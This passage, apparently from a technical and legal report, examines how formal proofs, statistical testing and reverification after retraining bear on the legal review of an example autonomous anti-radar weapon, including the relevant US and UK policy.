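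### Enemies who break assumptions on purpose

Engineers of civil aircraft work with a similar list of assumptions, but most of the failures they plan for are accidents. A storm is no more likely to arrive because a proof excludes it. If the navigation receiver and the camera each fail on one flight in 1,000, and the failures are independent, both fail together on one flight in a million. Civil engineers can often accept such a risk. Over a defended radar site, an enemy can jam the receiver and lay smoke in front of the camera at the same time, and then both fail on every flight. Test flights at home would not reveal how often this will happen. (Civil aircraft also meet jamming and sabotage, but their designers don't have to assume that someone will attack every flight.)

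An enemy who learns a proof's assumptions knows what to attack. If the proof assumes position errors of at most 30 meters, the enemy will try to cause larger ones. Armed forces therefore have a reason to keep the assumptions secret, but the lawyers and the commander need to know them to decide where they can use the weapon.

The enemy usually wants only to protect the radar and may not care where the weapon goes instead. A false signal that moves the weapon one kilometer off course serves that purpose, even if the weapon then circles over a village outside the square.

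An enemy can't fake gravity or change the wind, although it can choose when to move its radars. Engineers could try to do without the assumptions that an enemy can break, but the guarantee would be much weaker. Without any position readings, the boundary proof could rely only on the weapon's speed and flight time. At 50 meters per second, with a tailwind of 10 meters per second, the weapon covers up to 108 kilometers in 30 minutes, so engineers could prove only that it comes down within that distance of its starting point.

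## Weighing statistical evidence against proof

Engineers cannot prove that the example weapon's recognizer tells buses from radars, but they can show it a large number of buses and count its mistakes. Much of the evidence in a legal review will come from tests like this. Even the assumptions behind the boundary proof, such as the limit on navigation errors, rest on measurements. A count always leaves some doubt, and how much depends on how many trials the engineers ran and how they chose them.

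### What a test without failures shows

Suppose the recognizer mislabels a fraction *p* of civilian vehicles as radars, and the engineers test it on *n* vehicles that they pick independently and at random. The chance that it makes no mistake is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. The 95% upper bound on *p* is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

**1 − 0.05^(1/*n*), or about 3/*n***

After the recognizer classifies 100 vehicles without a mistake, the upper bound on its error rate is about 3%. To show that the rate is at most 1 in 1,000, the engineers need to test it on 2,995 vehicles without a mistake. If it makes one mistake, they need about 4,740 vehicles in all.

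Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) explain in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that the 95% means a test result this good would have had at most a 5% chance of happening if the true rate were above the bound. It is easily misread as a 95% probability that the rate is below the bound. If 100 contractors submitted recognizers that each failed slightly more than once in 1,000 vehicles, about five would still pass.

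The formula also requires independent trials. A camera taking ten images a second collects 2,995 images of one bus in five minutes, but these amount to little more than one trial, because a recognizer that gets the first image right will probably get the next one right too. In *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests*, Salako and Zhao (2022) account for this dependence by adding a second unknown, the probability that a run fails if the previous run failed. For the example weapon, it is safer to count each vehicle, or even each flight, as one trial.

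The records must also distinguish kinds of mistake. If a log lists four errors in 50,000 decisions, reviewers need to know how many were civilian vehicles labeled as radars and how many were missed radars. In *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software*, Salako and Muhammad (2026) found that data without such detail can lead to dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when assessors try to use it cautiously. They also point out that an intervention can hide the right answer. If a monitor stops an attack, engineers still have to find out what the target was before they can record the decision as correct.

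### A numerical limit in the law on mines

Weapons law contains a limit of 1 in 1,000, though for a different kind of failure. *Protocol II as Amended on 3 May 1996* (1996), a CCW protocol on mines and booby-traps, sets two limits for anti-personnel mines that aircraft or artillery scatter from a distance. Their makers must design and build them so that no more than 10% of activated mines fail to self-destruct within 30 days. Each mine also needs a backup that disables it, such as a battery that runs down. With both features, no more than one activated mine in 1,000 may still function as a mine after 120 days. The same limits apply to mines that soldiers lay by hand outside marked and guarded areas.

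The technical annex that contains these limits doesn't say how many mines a state must test or how confident it must be. To reach 95% confidence by testing whole mines, a state would need 2,995 without a failure. It could test far fewer by checking the two features separately. If at most 10% of mines fail to self-destruct and at most 1% of backups fail, then at most 1 in 1,000 mines should fail both ways. Showing each rate with 95% confidence takes only 29 mines and 299 backups, all without a failure. But the combined confidence then drops to about 90%, and multiplying the rates works only if the two features fail independently, which they might not if, for example, freezing weather can disable both.

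The limit governs only how long a mine stays dangerous, and a mine that works perfectly will explode under a child as readily as under a soldier. The same protocol's rule on distinction sets no numerical limit and prohibits any placement of a mine that "is not on, or directed against, a military objective". The mine limit is therefore a precedent for writing a failure rate into weapons law, but it gives the reviewers no acceptable rate for mistaking buses for radars. Many states also came to regard such limits as inadequate and, as the ICRC describes, moved from restricting anti-personnel mines to banning them completely.

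### Failure rates too low to test

Butler and Finelli, two NASA researchers, argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that no practical amount of testing can show that software meets the failure rates engineers require of systems such as aircraft controls. Their example is a system allowed a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a 10-hour mission. At that rate, it would run for an average of 10 billion hours before failing. Observing a single failure would take about 1.14 million years with one copy of the system or 114 years with 10,000 copies, and one failure is too few for a good estimate.

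They also considered two shortcuts. The first is to remove bugs one at a time and extrapolate from the improvement. In one experimental program, the failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first repair to 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years of testing. The second is to run several separately written programs and let them vote. This multiplies small probabilities, as with the two features of the mine. But engineers would again need an impractical number of tests to confirm that the programs fail independently at such low rates.

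The example weapon could be acceptable with a much higher failure rate than an airliner's controls. A test of 2,995 half-hour flights takes about 1,500 flying hours, or 62 days with one weapon flying continuously. Showing a failure rate of one in a million flights would take one weapon 171 years. Testing can therefore support a claim like the mine limit, but it can't come close to supporting a claim about "any and all possible strikes".

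### Combining tests with earlier evidence

Butler and Finelli treat software as a black box. Engineers usually know something about the software before they test it, and Bayesian statistics lets them use that knowledge. An assessor starts with a prior, a judgment of how likely each possible failure rate seems, and updates it with the test results. The prior matters greatly when the tests produce no failures. An assessor who starts by treating every failure rate as equally likely and then sees 2,995 failure-free flights should expect only about an even chance that the next 2,995 will also be failure-free.

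Few assessors could justify a complete prior. Zhao and colleagues ask for much less, such as a confidence *θ* that the failure rate is no higher than an engineering goal *ε*. Many priors fit that statement, and the method uses the one that leads to the least favorable result. After *n* trials without a failure, the confidence that the rate is at most *p* is then at least

***θ*(1 − *ε*)ⁿ / [*θ*(1 − *ε*)ⁿ + (1 − *θ*)(1 − *p*)ⁿ]**

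Let the goal *ε* be 1 in 10,000 and the required limit *p* be 1 in 1,000. To reach 95% confidence, the engineers need this many trials without a failure:

| Confidence in the goal before testing | Trials needed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 3,270 |
| 80% | 1,731 |
| 90% | 830 |

With a prior as weak as 50%, the engineers need more trials than the 2,995 in the ordinary calculation, although the comparison is rough because "95% confidence" means something different in each. One failure also increases the number of trials needed, because it is evidence that the system never met its goal. If the engineers start with a prior of 80% and accept that no such weapon could fail less than once in a million trials, one failure raises the requirement from 1,731 trials to about 8,470 by the formula of Zhao and colleagues.

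Proofs can contribute to prior confidence. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) calculates the probability of failure by multiplying the probability that a program contains a fault by the probability that a faulty program will fail. If proofs and inspections make engineers 90% sure that the weapon's boundary monitor has no faults, and a faulty monitor would fail on one flight in 100, the overall probability of failure on a given flight is 1 in 1,000. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing the 90% on how many similar systems with similar proofs turned out to be free of safety faults.

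This works better for the monitor than for the recognizer. *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* (Ashmore, 2014), from Britain's defense research laboratory, concludes that engineers can quantify software reliability in some cases but probably not in all. A robustness certificate for photographs of buses gives little reason to believe that the recognizer will mislabel fewer than one bus in 10,000 on the road, and reviewers should be suspicious of a contractor who enters 90% for that claim.

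### Probabilistic guarantees for large networks

Some verifiers now use statistics where a proof would take too long. The method in *NNV3* is based on conformal prediction, which uses errors on a random sample to limit the error on the next random input. It has four steps:

1. Train a simpler substitute network to imitate the real one on inputs from the set *X*.
2. Draw new inputs from *X* at random and measure how far the substitute's answers are from the real network's.
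3. Sort these errors and widen the substitute's set of possible outputs by one of the largest.
4. Check whether the widened set satisfies the specification.

The guarantee is that, with at least 99.9% confidence over the draw of the sample, at least 99.9% of further inputs from the same distribution will give outputs inside the widened set. The arithmetic is much like that for a test without failures. If the tool widens the set by the largest error, it needs 6,905 samples. NNV uses 9,230, which is exactly the number required if it widens the set by the second-largest error.

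The method's running time depends mainly on how long the network takes to run, so it can handle networks too large for a sound proof. The developers of NNV tried it on three randomly chosen properties of the small YOLO detector from the verification competition, and the tool reported that all three held, after 111 to 132 seconds each. They describe this as a demonstration that the method is feasible, and have also applied it to large networks that outline lungs in X-ray images. NNV's successor n2v, written in Python, offers the same kind of guarantee. Ladner and colleagues credit NNV with 1,028 proved properties in the 2026 competition and n2v with 632, but they don't separate probabilistic results from sound ones in those totals.

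The distribution is the weak point for a weapons reviewer. *Probabilistic Robustness Analysis in High Dimensional Space* (2025), which describes the method in more detail, states the guarantee for unseen inputs drawn from a chosen distribution over the input set. For the YOLO properties, that set contains images that differ from one photograph by at most one step per color value, so the guarantee covers random noise on that photograph and not the next vehicle on the road. The guarantee also permits exceptions. If it applied to the school-bus set, the number of images in the excepted 0.1% would still have about 859,000 digits. A randomized smoothing certificate, by contrast, covers every change within its limit, with a small chance of error.

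*Probabilistic Verification of Neural Networks using Branch and Bound* (Boetius, Leue and Sutter, 2024) presents an algorithm that calculates sound upper and lower bounds on the probability of an output without sampling, given a probability distribution for the inputs. In the one-input network from the first section, the output equals *x* up to 1 and stays at 1 from there to 2. If *x* is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 2, the algorithm can find the probability that the output is at least 0.5 by first splitting the range at 1. The upper half always qualifies and the lower half is undecided, so the probability is between 50% and 100%. Splitting the lower half at 0.5 then gives a probability of exactly 75%.

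On several benchmarks, this approach cut solving times from tens of minutes to tens of seconds. It could suit the weapon's flight controller if meteorologists can supply a distribution of wind speeds. It can't be used in the same way for the recognizer, because nobody can write down the probability of every image the camera might take.

### When the sample no longer matches the field

Suppose the recognizer mislabels 0.1% of civilian vehicles in clear weather and 5% in fog, and the engineers tested it only in clear weather. If the weapon meets 30% of its vehicles in fog, the rate becomes

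0.7 × 0.1% + 0.3 × 5% = 1.57%

which is almost 16 times the measured rate. The test was correct for the conditions it sampled. Engineers can measure each condition separately, but then every condition needs its own trials. Showing a rate of 1 in 1,000 in each of ten conditions takes 29,950 vehicles without a mistake. War also produces conditions that no peacetime sample includes, such as families fleeing in cars with mattresses tied to the roof.

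Zhao and colleagues extend their method to systems that move to a new environment. Some of the earlier evidence still counts if assessors have good reason to believe the new environment is less demanding. It would be hard to argue that a defended radar site is less demanding. The ICRC lists hacking, false signals and deliberate deception among the dangers that peacetime tests do not reproduce to the same degree, and concludes that armed conflict makes these weapons "inherently less reliable".

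An enemy who chooses the inputs can make a measured error rate meaningless. If one paint pattern in 1,000 hides a radar from the recognizer, random tests will give a miss rate of 0.1%. An enemy who finds that pattern will paint it on every radar, raising the miss rate to 100%. Similarly, if one altered image in a million in a perturbation set fools the network, a random sample of 9,230 has a 99% chance of containing none, while an attack that follows the network's weaknesses may find one quickly.

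A proof covers even the worst input in the set, but neither kind of evidence applies if the enemy chooses an input outside it.

| Evidence | Covers | Assumes | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sound proof | Every input in a stated set | The model, software and hardware match the proof's assumptions | Everything outside the set |
| Test without failures | The average failure rate, with stated confidence | Independent trials that resemble future use | Rare failures, new conditions and inputs that an enemy selects |
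| Conformal guarantee | A stated share of random inputs, with stated confidence | New inputs come from the sampled distribution | The remaining share, which may include the dangerous inputs |
| Sound probability bounds | The exact probability, between two limits | The stated input distribution is correct | Errors in that distribution |

A field test also uses the real camera, processor and weather, so it can expose a mistaken assumption that the engineers never thought to list.

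### A proved controller and a 98% recognizer

Suppose the engineers have proved that the flight controller keeps the weapon inside the square, and have measured the recognizer's accuracy at 98% on 1,000 vehicles. A contractor might describe the result as a formally verified weapon. But the claim that matters to the reviewers is that the weapon stays inside the square *and* labels vehicles correctly. Its probability can't be higher than that of either part:

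P(both) ≤ P(correct label) = 98%

The proof can't raise the 98% figure, even if its assumptions hold on every flight. That figure is an estimate from 1,000 trials with 20 mistakes. The 95% upper confidence bound on the error rate is about 2.9%, so the engineers can claim only 97.1%. *NNV3* likewise treats the final verdict of an analysis as probabilistic if any step is.

That figure is for one vehicle, and a weapon on a 30-minute search encounters many. Suppose there are 40 civilian vehicles and one radar in the square, and the recognizer mislabels 2% of the civilian vehicles as radars. The weapon encounters the vehicles in random order and attacks the first one it labels a radar. If the mistakes are independent, it attacks a civilian vehicle before reaching the radar on about 31% of flights.

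The proof is still useful because it rules out those attacks in the town beyond the boundary. Reviewers should therefore ask for the proof, which covers every flight that meets its assumptions, separately from the error rate, which applies to certain vehicles in certain conditions. A single combined score would hide which part of the weapon needs a restriction.

### Whether a commander can rely on probabilities

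The ICRC doubts that a commander could anticipate the effects of a complex swarm from probability distributions, so it concludes that such swarms would probably be indiscriminate by nature. Its concern is behavior that emerges when many units interact, so it doesn't directly apply to a single munition with a frozen network. But the reasoning could extend to such a munition, because the commander who launches the example weapon knows only a probability that it will strike a radar rather than a bus.

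Taken as a general rule, this argument would also rule out ordinary munitions, which armed forces accept on the same sort of evidence. Gunners describe an artillery shell's accuracy by the radius of the circle in which half the shells land. If that radius is 50 meters and the misses follow the usual bell-shaped pattern, about 6% of shells land more than 100 meters from the aim point and 0.2% more than 150 meters from it. Nobody can predict where the next shell will land. The law also tolerates duds. The preamble to the CCW's *Protocol on Explosive Remnants of War* refers to "voluntary best practices" for making munitions more reliable, and the mine protocol expressly permits a small failure rate. The ICRC itself ties the ban on indiscriminate weapons to reliability and accuracy, which engineers can only measure statistically.

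The comparison shows that a probability can be good enough for a lawful attack, but not that the recognizer's error rate is. A shell's misses cluster around a point that the gunner chose, so the commander can check on a map what lies within 150 meters before deciding whether to fire. A recognizer's mistakes occur wherever there is a confusing vehicle, which may be 8 kilometers from the nearest radar. The shell's pattern also stays much the same from one battlefield to the next, while the recognizer's error rate can change with the weather, the traffic or a vehicle's paint. Whether a commander could reasonably foresee the effects therefore depends on how stable the distribution of errors is and whether the commander can do anything about them.

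For the example weapon, the commander's best means of control is the choice of area. With two civilian vehicles in the square instead of 40, the weapon, using the same recognizer, attacks a civilian vehicle before reaching the radar on about 2% of flights instead of 31%. The 2% figure depends on a traffic count for one square, so it is useful only if the weapon stays there, and the boundary proof is the evidence that it will.

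## Repeating proofs and legal review after retraining

Suppose the example weapon passes its legal review, and six months later the enemy fields a new type of air-defense radar that the recognizer wasn't trained to identify. The engineers retrain the recognizer on photographs of the new radar. They then have to work out which of their proofs and test results still apply, and the lawyers have to decide whether the change requires another review.

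A proof about a neural network concerns one exact set of weights. Take the one-input network described earlier, and call the weight on its second neuron *w*:

*f*(*x*) = max(0, *x*) − *w* · max(0, *x* − 1)

With *w* = 1, the output never exceeds 1 for inputs from 0 to 2. If retraining lowers *w* to 0.9, the output at 2 is 2 − 0.9 = 1.1, so the claim is false. If retraining raises *w* to 1.1, the claim is still true, but the old proof no longer applies, because it relied on the output being exactly 1 for every input above 1. Engineers can't tell whether the claim still holds without redoing some of the work.

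### What the new radar type changes

Only the recognizer's weights have changed, so much of the other evidence may survive:

| Evidence | After the update | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Proofs about the recognizer, such as the school-bus proof | Void | They concern the old weights |
| The recognizer's measured accuracy | Void | It describes the old recognizer |
| Perception contract | Half survives | The safety proof involves no images, but engineers must measure the position errors again |
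| Proof that the flight controller stays inside the square | Survives | Its weights are the same, and the proof covers every target point in the square |
| Release rule in the engagement layer | Survives if "radar" is still one yes-or-no input | A separate label or threshold for the new type would change the model |
| Monitor and fallback | Survive if the timing is unchanged | The vehicle flies as before |

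The boundary proof's timing condition is easy to overlook. If the new recognizer is larger and shares a processor with the flight software, steering commands may arrive late. The proof would then no longer apply, even though the flight controller itself was unchanged.

The engineers can reuse their test photographs, but only if they didn't train the new recognizer on them.

### Reusing the cases of an old proof

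When *w* rises from 1 to 1.1, the old division into cases still works. When *x* is below 1, the output is *x*, and when *x* is above 1, the output is 1.1 − 0.1*x*, which is less than 1. The verifier has to calculate new bounds but doesn't have to search for the right place to split.

*Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) presents IVAN, a tool built on this idea. IVAN stores the tree of cases from the old proof and starts the new proof from the final cases, at the ends of the branches. In the paper's worked example, a proof from scratch requires bounds for nine cases, four of which have to be split because their bounds are too loose. Starting from the five final cases skips those four. IVAN also removes splits that helped little in the old proof, which leaves three cases.

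IVAN was on average 2.4 times as fast as starting over for image classifiers and 3.8 times as fast for the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks. In the best case, the time fell from 75.5 seconds to 1.7. The networks had between 300 and 9,508 neurons, and the updates in these tests only rounded the weights to fewer digits, which changes them slightly. When Ugare and colleagues changed every weight at random by up to 2%, IVAN was still 1.3 to 2 times as fast. With changes of up to 10%, it was slower than starting over on four of five networks, because the old cases no longer suited the new weights.

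A poor match slows verification but can't produce a false proof, because IVAN always recalculates the bounds for the new weights. Other shortcuts need more care. *Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) describes a method in which the verifier records combinations of neuron states it has ruled out, so that it can skip them in related queries. A combination that is impossible with the old weights may be possible with the new ones, so reusing these records after retraining without checking them could make the verifier miss a counterexample.

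Recent results suggest that the savings are modest. *MUC-G4* (2025) found that old proofs carry over better to networks with rounded weights than to pruned networks, from which engineers have removed some connections. It also acknowledges that its overall speed may be unsatisfactory. *Uncovering the Limits of Proof Sharing for Neural Networks* (2026) studied reusing parts of proofs as templates. Where templates worked, its automatic method for choosing them was on average only 1.13 times as fast as earlier template reuse, and at best 2.1 times as fast as using no templates.

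These methods fit the example weapon's small flight controller. But every new radar type changes the recognizer, for which engineers have no completed proof to reuse.

### Bounding the difference between two networks

Instead of proving the property again, engineers can prove that the new network's output stays close to the old one's. This is called differential verification. For the one-input network, let the old weight be 1 and the new one 1.1. With separate interval bounds, the old output lies between −1 and 2 and the new one between −1.1 and 2, so a verifier could conclude only that they differ by at most 3.1. If it subtracts the networks first, their identical first terms cancel:

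*f*new(*x*) − *f*old(*x*) = −0.1 · max(0, *x* − 1)

This lies between −0.1 and 0, so the new output is never higher than the old one, and the old limit of 1 still holds.

As with a quantized recognizer, a small enough bound on the difference between the old and new networks' outputs could extend the school-bus proof to the retrained network. The engineers would prove such a bound only for civilian vehicles, because the update is meant to change the output for the new radar by a large amount.

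*ReluDiff* (2020) introduced this way of following the difference through the layers, and *NeuroDiff* (Paulsen, 2020) tightened the bounds. *Revisiting Differential Verification* (Teuber, Kern and colleagues, 2024) presented a newer tool, VeryDiff, and compared it with the general verifier α,β-CROWN on networks and their pruned versions. For ACAS Xu, VeryDiff proved 150 bounds on the difference and α,β-CROWN proved 121. On problems that both solved, VeryDiff was typically 15 times as fast. For networks that read handwritten digits, VeryDiff proved 352 bounds and α,β-CROWN proved 175. VeryDiff's advantage can shrink as the two networks' weights move further apart, so it would help less after thorough retraining than after light pruning.

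VeryDiff's method didn't help to prove that two networks always give the same *label*, and even slowed the proofs down. If the old network only narrowly prefers "bus" to "radar", a tiny difference in scores can reverse the order. Teuber and colleagues therefore suggest requiring the same label only where the old network is confident. A confidence of at least *δ* means that the winning label's raw score leads every other by at least

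ln(*δ* / (1 − *δ*))

For *δ* = 0.9 the lead is about 2.2, so the label can't change if every raw score changes by less than 1.1. On networks for a particle-physics experiment, VeryDiff proved 77 properties of this kind, compared with 18 for α,β-CROWN.

A proof that the new network agrees with the old one also shows that it repeats the old one's mistakes. If the old recognizer confidently labeled a crane truck a radar, the new one must do so too. Such a proof gives a reviewer no more reason to trust the new network than the evidence gave for trusting the old one.

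### Verifying a range of weights in advance

Engineers can also verify a range of weights before an update. In the one-input network, the output for *x* above 1 is *x* − *w*(*x* − 1), which is at most 1 for every *w* of 1 or more. Engineers could therefore verify the network once for all *w* from 1 to 1.2, and any retraining that kept *w* in that range would need no new proof. *Online Verification of Deep Neural Networks under Domain Shift or Network Updates* (2021) does this by replacing each weight with an interval. If an update moves a weight outside its interval, engineers have to build new intervals and verify again.

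Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Safe Model Updates*, search for the largest such range. After each update, their software moves any weight that has left its interval back to the nearest allowed value. The guarantee holds for any new training data, even data chosen by an enemy.

However, it concerns average accuracy on the old task and not every input. It also rests on a sample, so it needs a safety margin. For *N* test images and a permitted error probability *β*, the margin is

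√(ln(1/*β*) / (2*N*))

With 1,000 vehicles and *β* = 5%, this is 3.9 percentage points. If the worst network in the range still classified 98% of the sample correctly, the engineers could claim only about 94%.

A narrow range can also prevent the network from learning. In one experiment with handwritten digits, a network confined to its safe range reached only 20% accuracy on the next pair of digits. It reached 73% when Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues used examples of those digits in advance to choose which weights could change. A weapon's engineers can't get such examples for a radar that the enemy hasn't yet shown.

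This problem is worse in deeper networks because the method uses interval bounds, which become looser from layer to layer, so the early layers may end up effectively frozen. In the tests on small color photographs, only the last layer of the network changed after the first task. Changing only the last layer might be enough to recognize a new radar that resembles the old ones, but probably not one that looks quite different.

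### When a change requires a new legal review

Article 36 applies to "new" weapons, and lawyers disagree about when a modified weapon becomes new. Buchan argues that it does so after a material change, which reviewers have to judge case by case. If a state modifies software that defends its own computer networks so that it can pursue attackers into theirs, it needs a new review. If it makes a drone smaller and lighter to save fuel, it doesn't. (A state also needs a new review when its legal obligations change, even if the weapon stays the same.)

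This test leads Buchan to reject continuous review of AI weapons. Australia's 2024 guide instead extends the review of autonomous weapons from inception through acquisition to "in-service use". Buchan lists Copeland, Liivoja and Sanders among the scholars who support continuous review. Britain said in 2016 that any change in a system's use or capability leads to further review, which seems to set a lower threshold than "material".

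The December 2025 draft from the UN Group of Governmental Experts on lethal autonomous weapons systems is closer to Buchan's view. The group provisionally agreed that states should review modifications with a "significant impact" on how a weapon identifies, selects and engages targets, or on its anticipated effects. Campaigners want the word "significant" removed.

The new radar type would probably require a review under any of these tests, because it changes what the weapon attacks. The vehicle carrying it may also resemble civilian vehicles, such as fuel tankers, that the old radar did not. The dispute matters more for routine updates, such as retraining the recognizer on better photographs of the same radar, because engineers may change its function without intending to.

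The lighter drone shows a weakness in judging a change by its purpose. If a smaller version of the example weapon could no longer hold a 45-degree bank, the proof about its fallback would no longer apply, and the weapon might leave the square. Reviewers who had approved the weapon because of that proof would no longer have grounds for their approval. It might be better to judge a change by whether it removes evidence the approval relied on. A state could then skip a review when all that evidence still holds, and review only the recognizer when nothing else has changed.

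Commanders also need some of this information. Buchan cites a 2023 meeting of experts whose participants wanted users to know the conditions for which reviewers had approved a weapon. Users could then tell whether they needed a further review or only ordinary legal advice about an operation.

### Whether a technical measure can decide what is material

Lawyers might prefer to rely on a number, such as the size of the change in the weights, instead of judging each case, but the size of a change is a poor guide to its effect. *Fine-Tuning Integrity for Modern Neural Networks* (2026) describes cryptographic proofs that a new network differs from a trusted one only within set limits, such as the total size of the changes or the number of weights changed. A contractor could prove this without revealing the weights, which would help guard against a supplier who secretly retrains the recognizer.

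Suppose the recognizer turns a raw score *z* into a score between 0 and 1 with the common formula 1/(1 + *e*^(−*z*)). A bus with a score of 0.88 has a raw score of 1.99, and the attack threshold of 0.9 corresponds to a raw score of 2.20. Adding 0.21 to a single constant in the last layer, a tiny change to the weights by any measure, moves the bus over the threshold and makes it a permitted target.

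A large change to the weights can also have no effect on what the network does. If engineers multiply a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias by 10 and divide its outgoing weights by 10, the network computes the same function, apart from rounding. They could do this to every hidden neuron without changing any label the network assigns.

Measures of behavior are better, but average accuracy is still too coarse because it doesn't show which vehicles are mislabeled. Suppose 20 of 1,000 test vehicles are school buses. If the old recognizer mislabeled 20 vehicles spread across all types, and the new one mislabels only the 20 buses, both are 98% accurate.

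Engineers can guard against this by testing each type of vehicle separately. *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (2026) tested a rule of this kind on a network that reads handwritten digits. When training continued on only five of the ten digits, overall accuracy fell from 95% to 73%. Mixing the old and new weights brought it back to about 95%, but the rule also rejected these mixtures, because 35 to 37 test images per digit were too few to measure accuracy within the tolerance of 3 percentage points. By the margin formula above, measuring accuracy that precisely for one type of vehicle takes about 1,660 examples at 95% confidence. If the engineers can't collect that many for every type, they can keep the old recognizer, which may miss the new radar but whose mistakes they have already measured.

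Whatever the measure, reviewers should compare each version with the last one they reviewed, because updates that each look insignificant can add up to a significant change. If the old recognizer scores the bus images at 0.7 or less and each update can raise the score by 0.03, the score could be as high as 0.88 after six updates. After the seventh it could reach 0.91, and the proof would no longer rule out an attack.

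### Weapons that learn during use

A weapon that adjusts its own weights in flight raises the same problem, but no engineers or lawyers are there to repeat the proof or the legal review. A proof made before launch covers the weights at launch. After the first adjustment, the weapon runs a different network, and the proof no longer applies unless it covered every adjustment the weapon could make.

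The method of Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues could in principle provide that. The weapon would learn from its sensor data, and fixed software would move any weight that left the verified range back into it. The guarantee holds for any training data, which is especially valuable here because the enemy controls much of what the sensors record. But the weapon could still learn to mislabel one type of bus without breaking a guarantee about average accuracy.

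The boundary is easier to protect. With the runtime monitor in place, the weapon would stay inside the square even if its flight controller learned in flight, as long as the monitor and fallback did not change.

None of the tests for when a weapon needs a new review works at this speed. The material change in Buchan's test could happen halfway through a 30-minute flight, and even a review that continues through a weapon's service life can't take place between one target and the next. The December 2025 draft of the GGE on LAWS therefore addresses the weapon's design. Under the draft, states should ensure that a weapon can't significantly modify its "mission parameters" without human intervention, including through real-time machine learning. The draft doesn't define "mission parameters", and if the term means the permitted targets, area and duration, the weapon could keep all three unchanged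 while its recognizer gradually came to accept other vehicles as radars.

Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues point to US Food and Drug Administration guidelines that allow planned updates to medical device software if the maker can show beforehand that the updates are safe. A weapons reviewer could likewise approve a verified range of weights, together with the software that enforces it. For the example weapon, learning in flight hardly seems worthwhile, because a successful flight destroys the weapon and whatever it has learned. The weapon could instead transmit its images to engineers, who could retrain the recognizer on the ground and test it before the next launch.

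## Using proofs in a legal review

Engineers can give the example weapon's reviewers a boundary proof, a count of the recognizer's mistakes and a long list of assumptions. The reviewers are lawyers, and few of them could check the proof. As Buchan argues, the technical experts therefore have to convince them, and any remaining doubt becomes a condition on the weapon's use or a reason to refuse it.

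Under this arrangement, a proof with clearly stated limits is more useful than a sweeping one, because a lawyer can turn each limit into a condition without knowing how the verifier works.

### Bringing lawyers in before the proof

Vestner and Rossi argue in *Legal Reviews of War Algorithms* that engineers should deal with an AI system's predictability during verification and validation, which generally come before the legal review. In military procurement, verification means checking that a system meets its requirements, and validation means checking that the requirements suit its task. Both can be done by any method, with or without a formal proof.

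This order spares lawyers a technical argument that they are badly placed to judge. But Vestner and Rossi also say that somebody has to translate the law into technical specifications, so the technical and legal assessments merge. If the engineers set the attack threshold and spend months on proofs before a lawyer sees it, the threshold will be hard to change. Lawyers therefore need to help write the specification, though they can leave the proof to the engineers.

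Wood and Hamilton (2026), in *Winning by the Rules*, propose placing legal and operational advisers inside defense firms, who would comment during development at the company's discretion. They warn that if a review begins only when a weapon is ready, it may find a defect that forces engineers to rework every version built on it. An adviser might point out early that a proof about tiny color changes is little help in the school bus example. But the advisers would add no oversight, and a person who helped write a specification shouldn't be the one who approves it.

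### What American and British policy requires

The United States has three separate processes, which Wood and Hamilton say draw on the same evidence. The law-of-war review assesses whether soldiers could use a weapon lawfully. A senior-level review, held before development and again before fielding, checks whether an autonomous weapon satisfies Pentagon policy. Test and evaluation establishes what the weapon can do.

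The policy is the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), usually called Directive 3000.09. It covers the example weapon because, once activated, the weapon selects and engages targets without further intervention. The Israeli Harpy, which has targeted radar emitters since the early 1990s, arguably meets the same definition, according to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*.

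The directive requires rigorous verification and validation of hardware and software, and realistic tests against adversaries who adapt. It also requires a weapon to complete its engagements within the time and area that its commander intends, or else break off or ask the operator. This is close to a property that engineers can prove, and the boundary proof is direct evidence for the area part. Another requirement, that people exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force, has no formal definition, so engineers can't turn it into a specification. According to Just Security, American diplomats described it in 2016 as deliberately vague because the right level depends on the circumstances.

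The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), signed on June 5, ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days and to review it every year. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* points out that this puts the directive on a fixed revision cycle for the first time. The 90-day deadline fell on September 3, but no new version seems to have become public by early December.

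The memorandum also calls for "testing, evaluation, validation, and verification". A proof can support a claim of reliability, which the memorandum defines as performing as required "under given conditions". But the memorandum defines robustness as maintaining performance in a variety of circumstances, including outside the intended operating conditions. A proof doesn't cover those conditions, so a contractor can't use one as evidence of robustness in this sense.

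Britain's main policy on military AI is Joint Service Publication 936, *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence*, from November 2024. It calls for project teams to plan testing, verification and validation throughout a system's life, and to give named senior officers responsibility for the ethical risks. An interim defense standard from 1991 went further by requiring formal methods for safety-critical military software, but the Ministry of Defence later replaced it with rules that let suppliers choose their evidence.

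All these policies therefore require testing but not a formal proof. A contractor may offer a proof as supporting evidence, and the reviewers have to decide how much weight to give it.

### An assurance case for the example weapon

Engineers can use an assurance case, a structured argument that links a claim to its evidence, to show how much each piece of evidence matters. They divide the main claim into smaller ones, and divide those again until each can be supported by a proof, a measurement or somebody's judgment. British defense safety rules have long required a version of this, called a safety case. A lawyer can follow the argument without checking the mathematics, and can see which claims would lose their support if one piece of evidence were wrong.

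Suppose the engineers have completed the proofs about the monitor, the fallback and the engagement layer, and that the 1,000 vehicles in the recognizer's test were all civilian. A short assurance case might look like this:

| Claim | Supporting item | Status | Condition of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays in its area | The monitor and fallback keep it inside the square if their assumptions hold | Proved | None |
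| | It can hold a 45-degree bank | Measured | Carry only the warheads used in flight tests |
| | The wind will not exceed 10 meters per second | Judged from a forecast | Do not launch if the forecast is higher |
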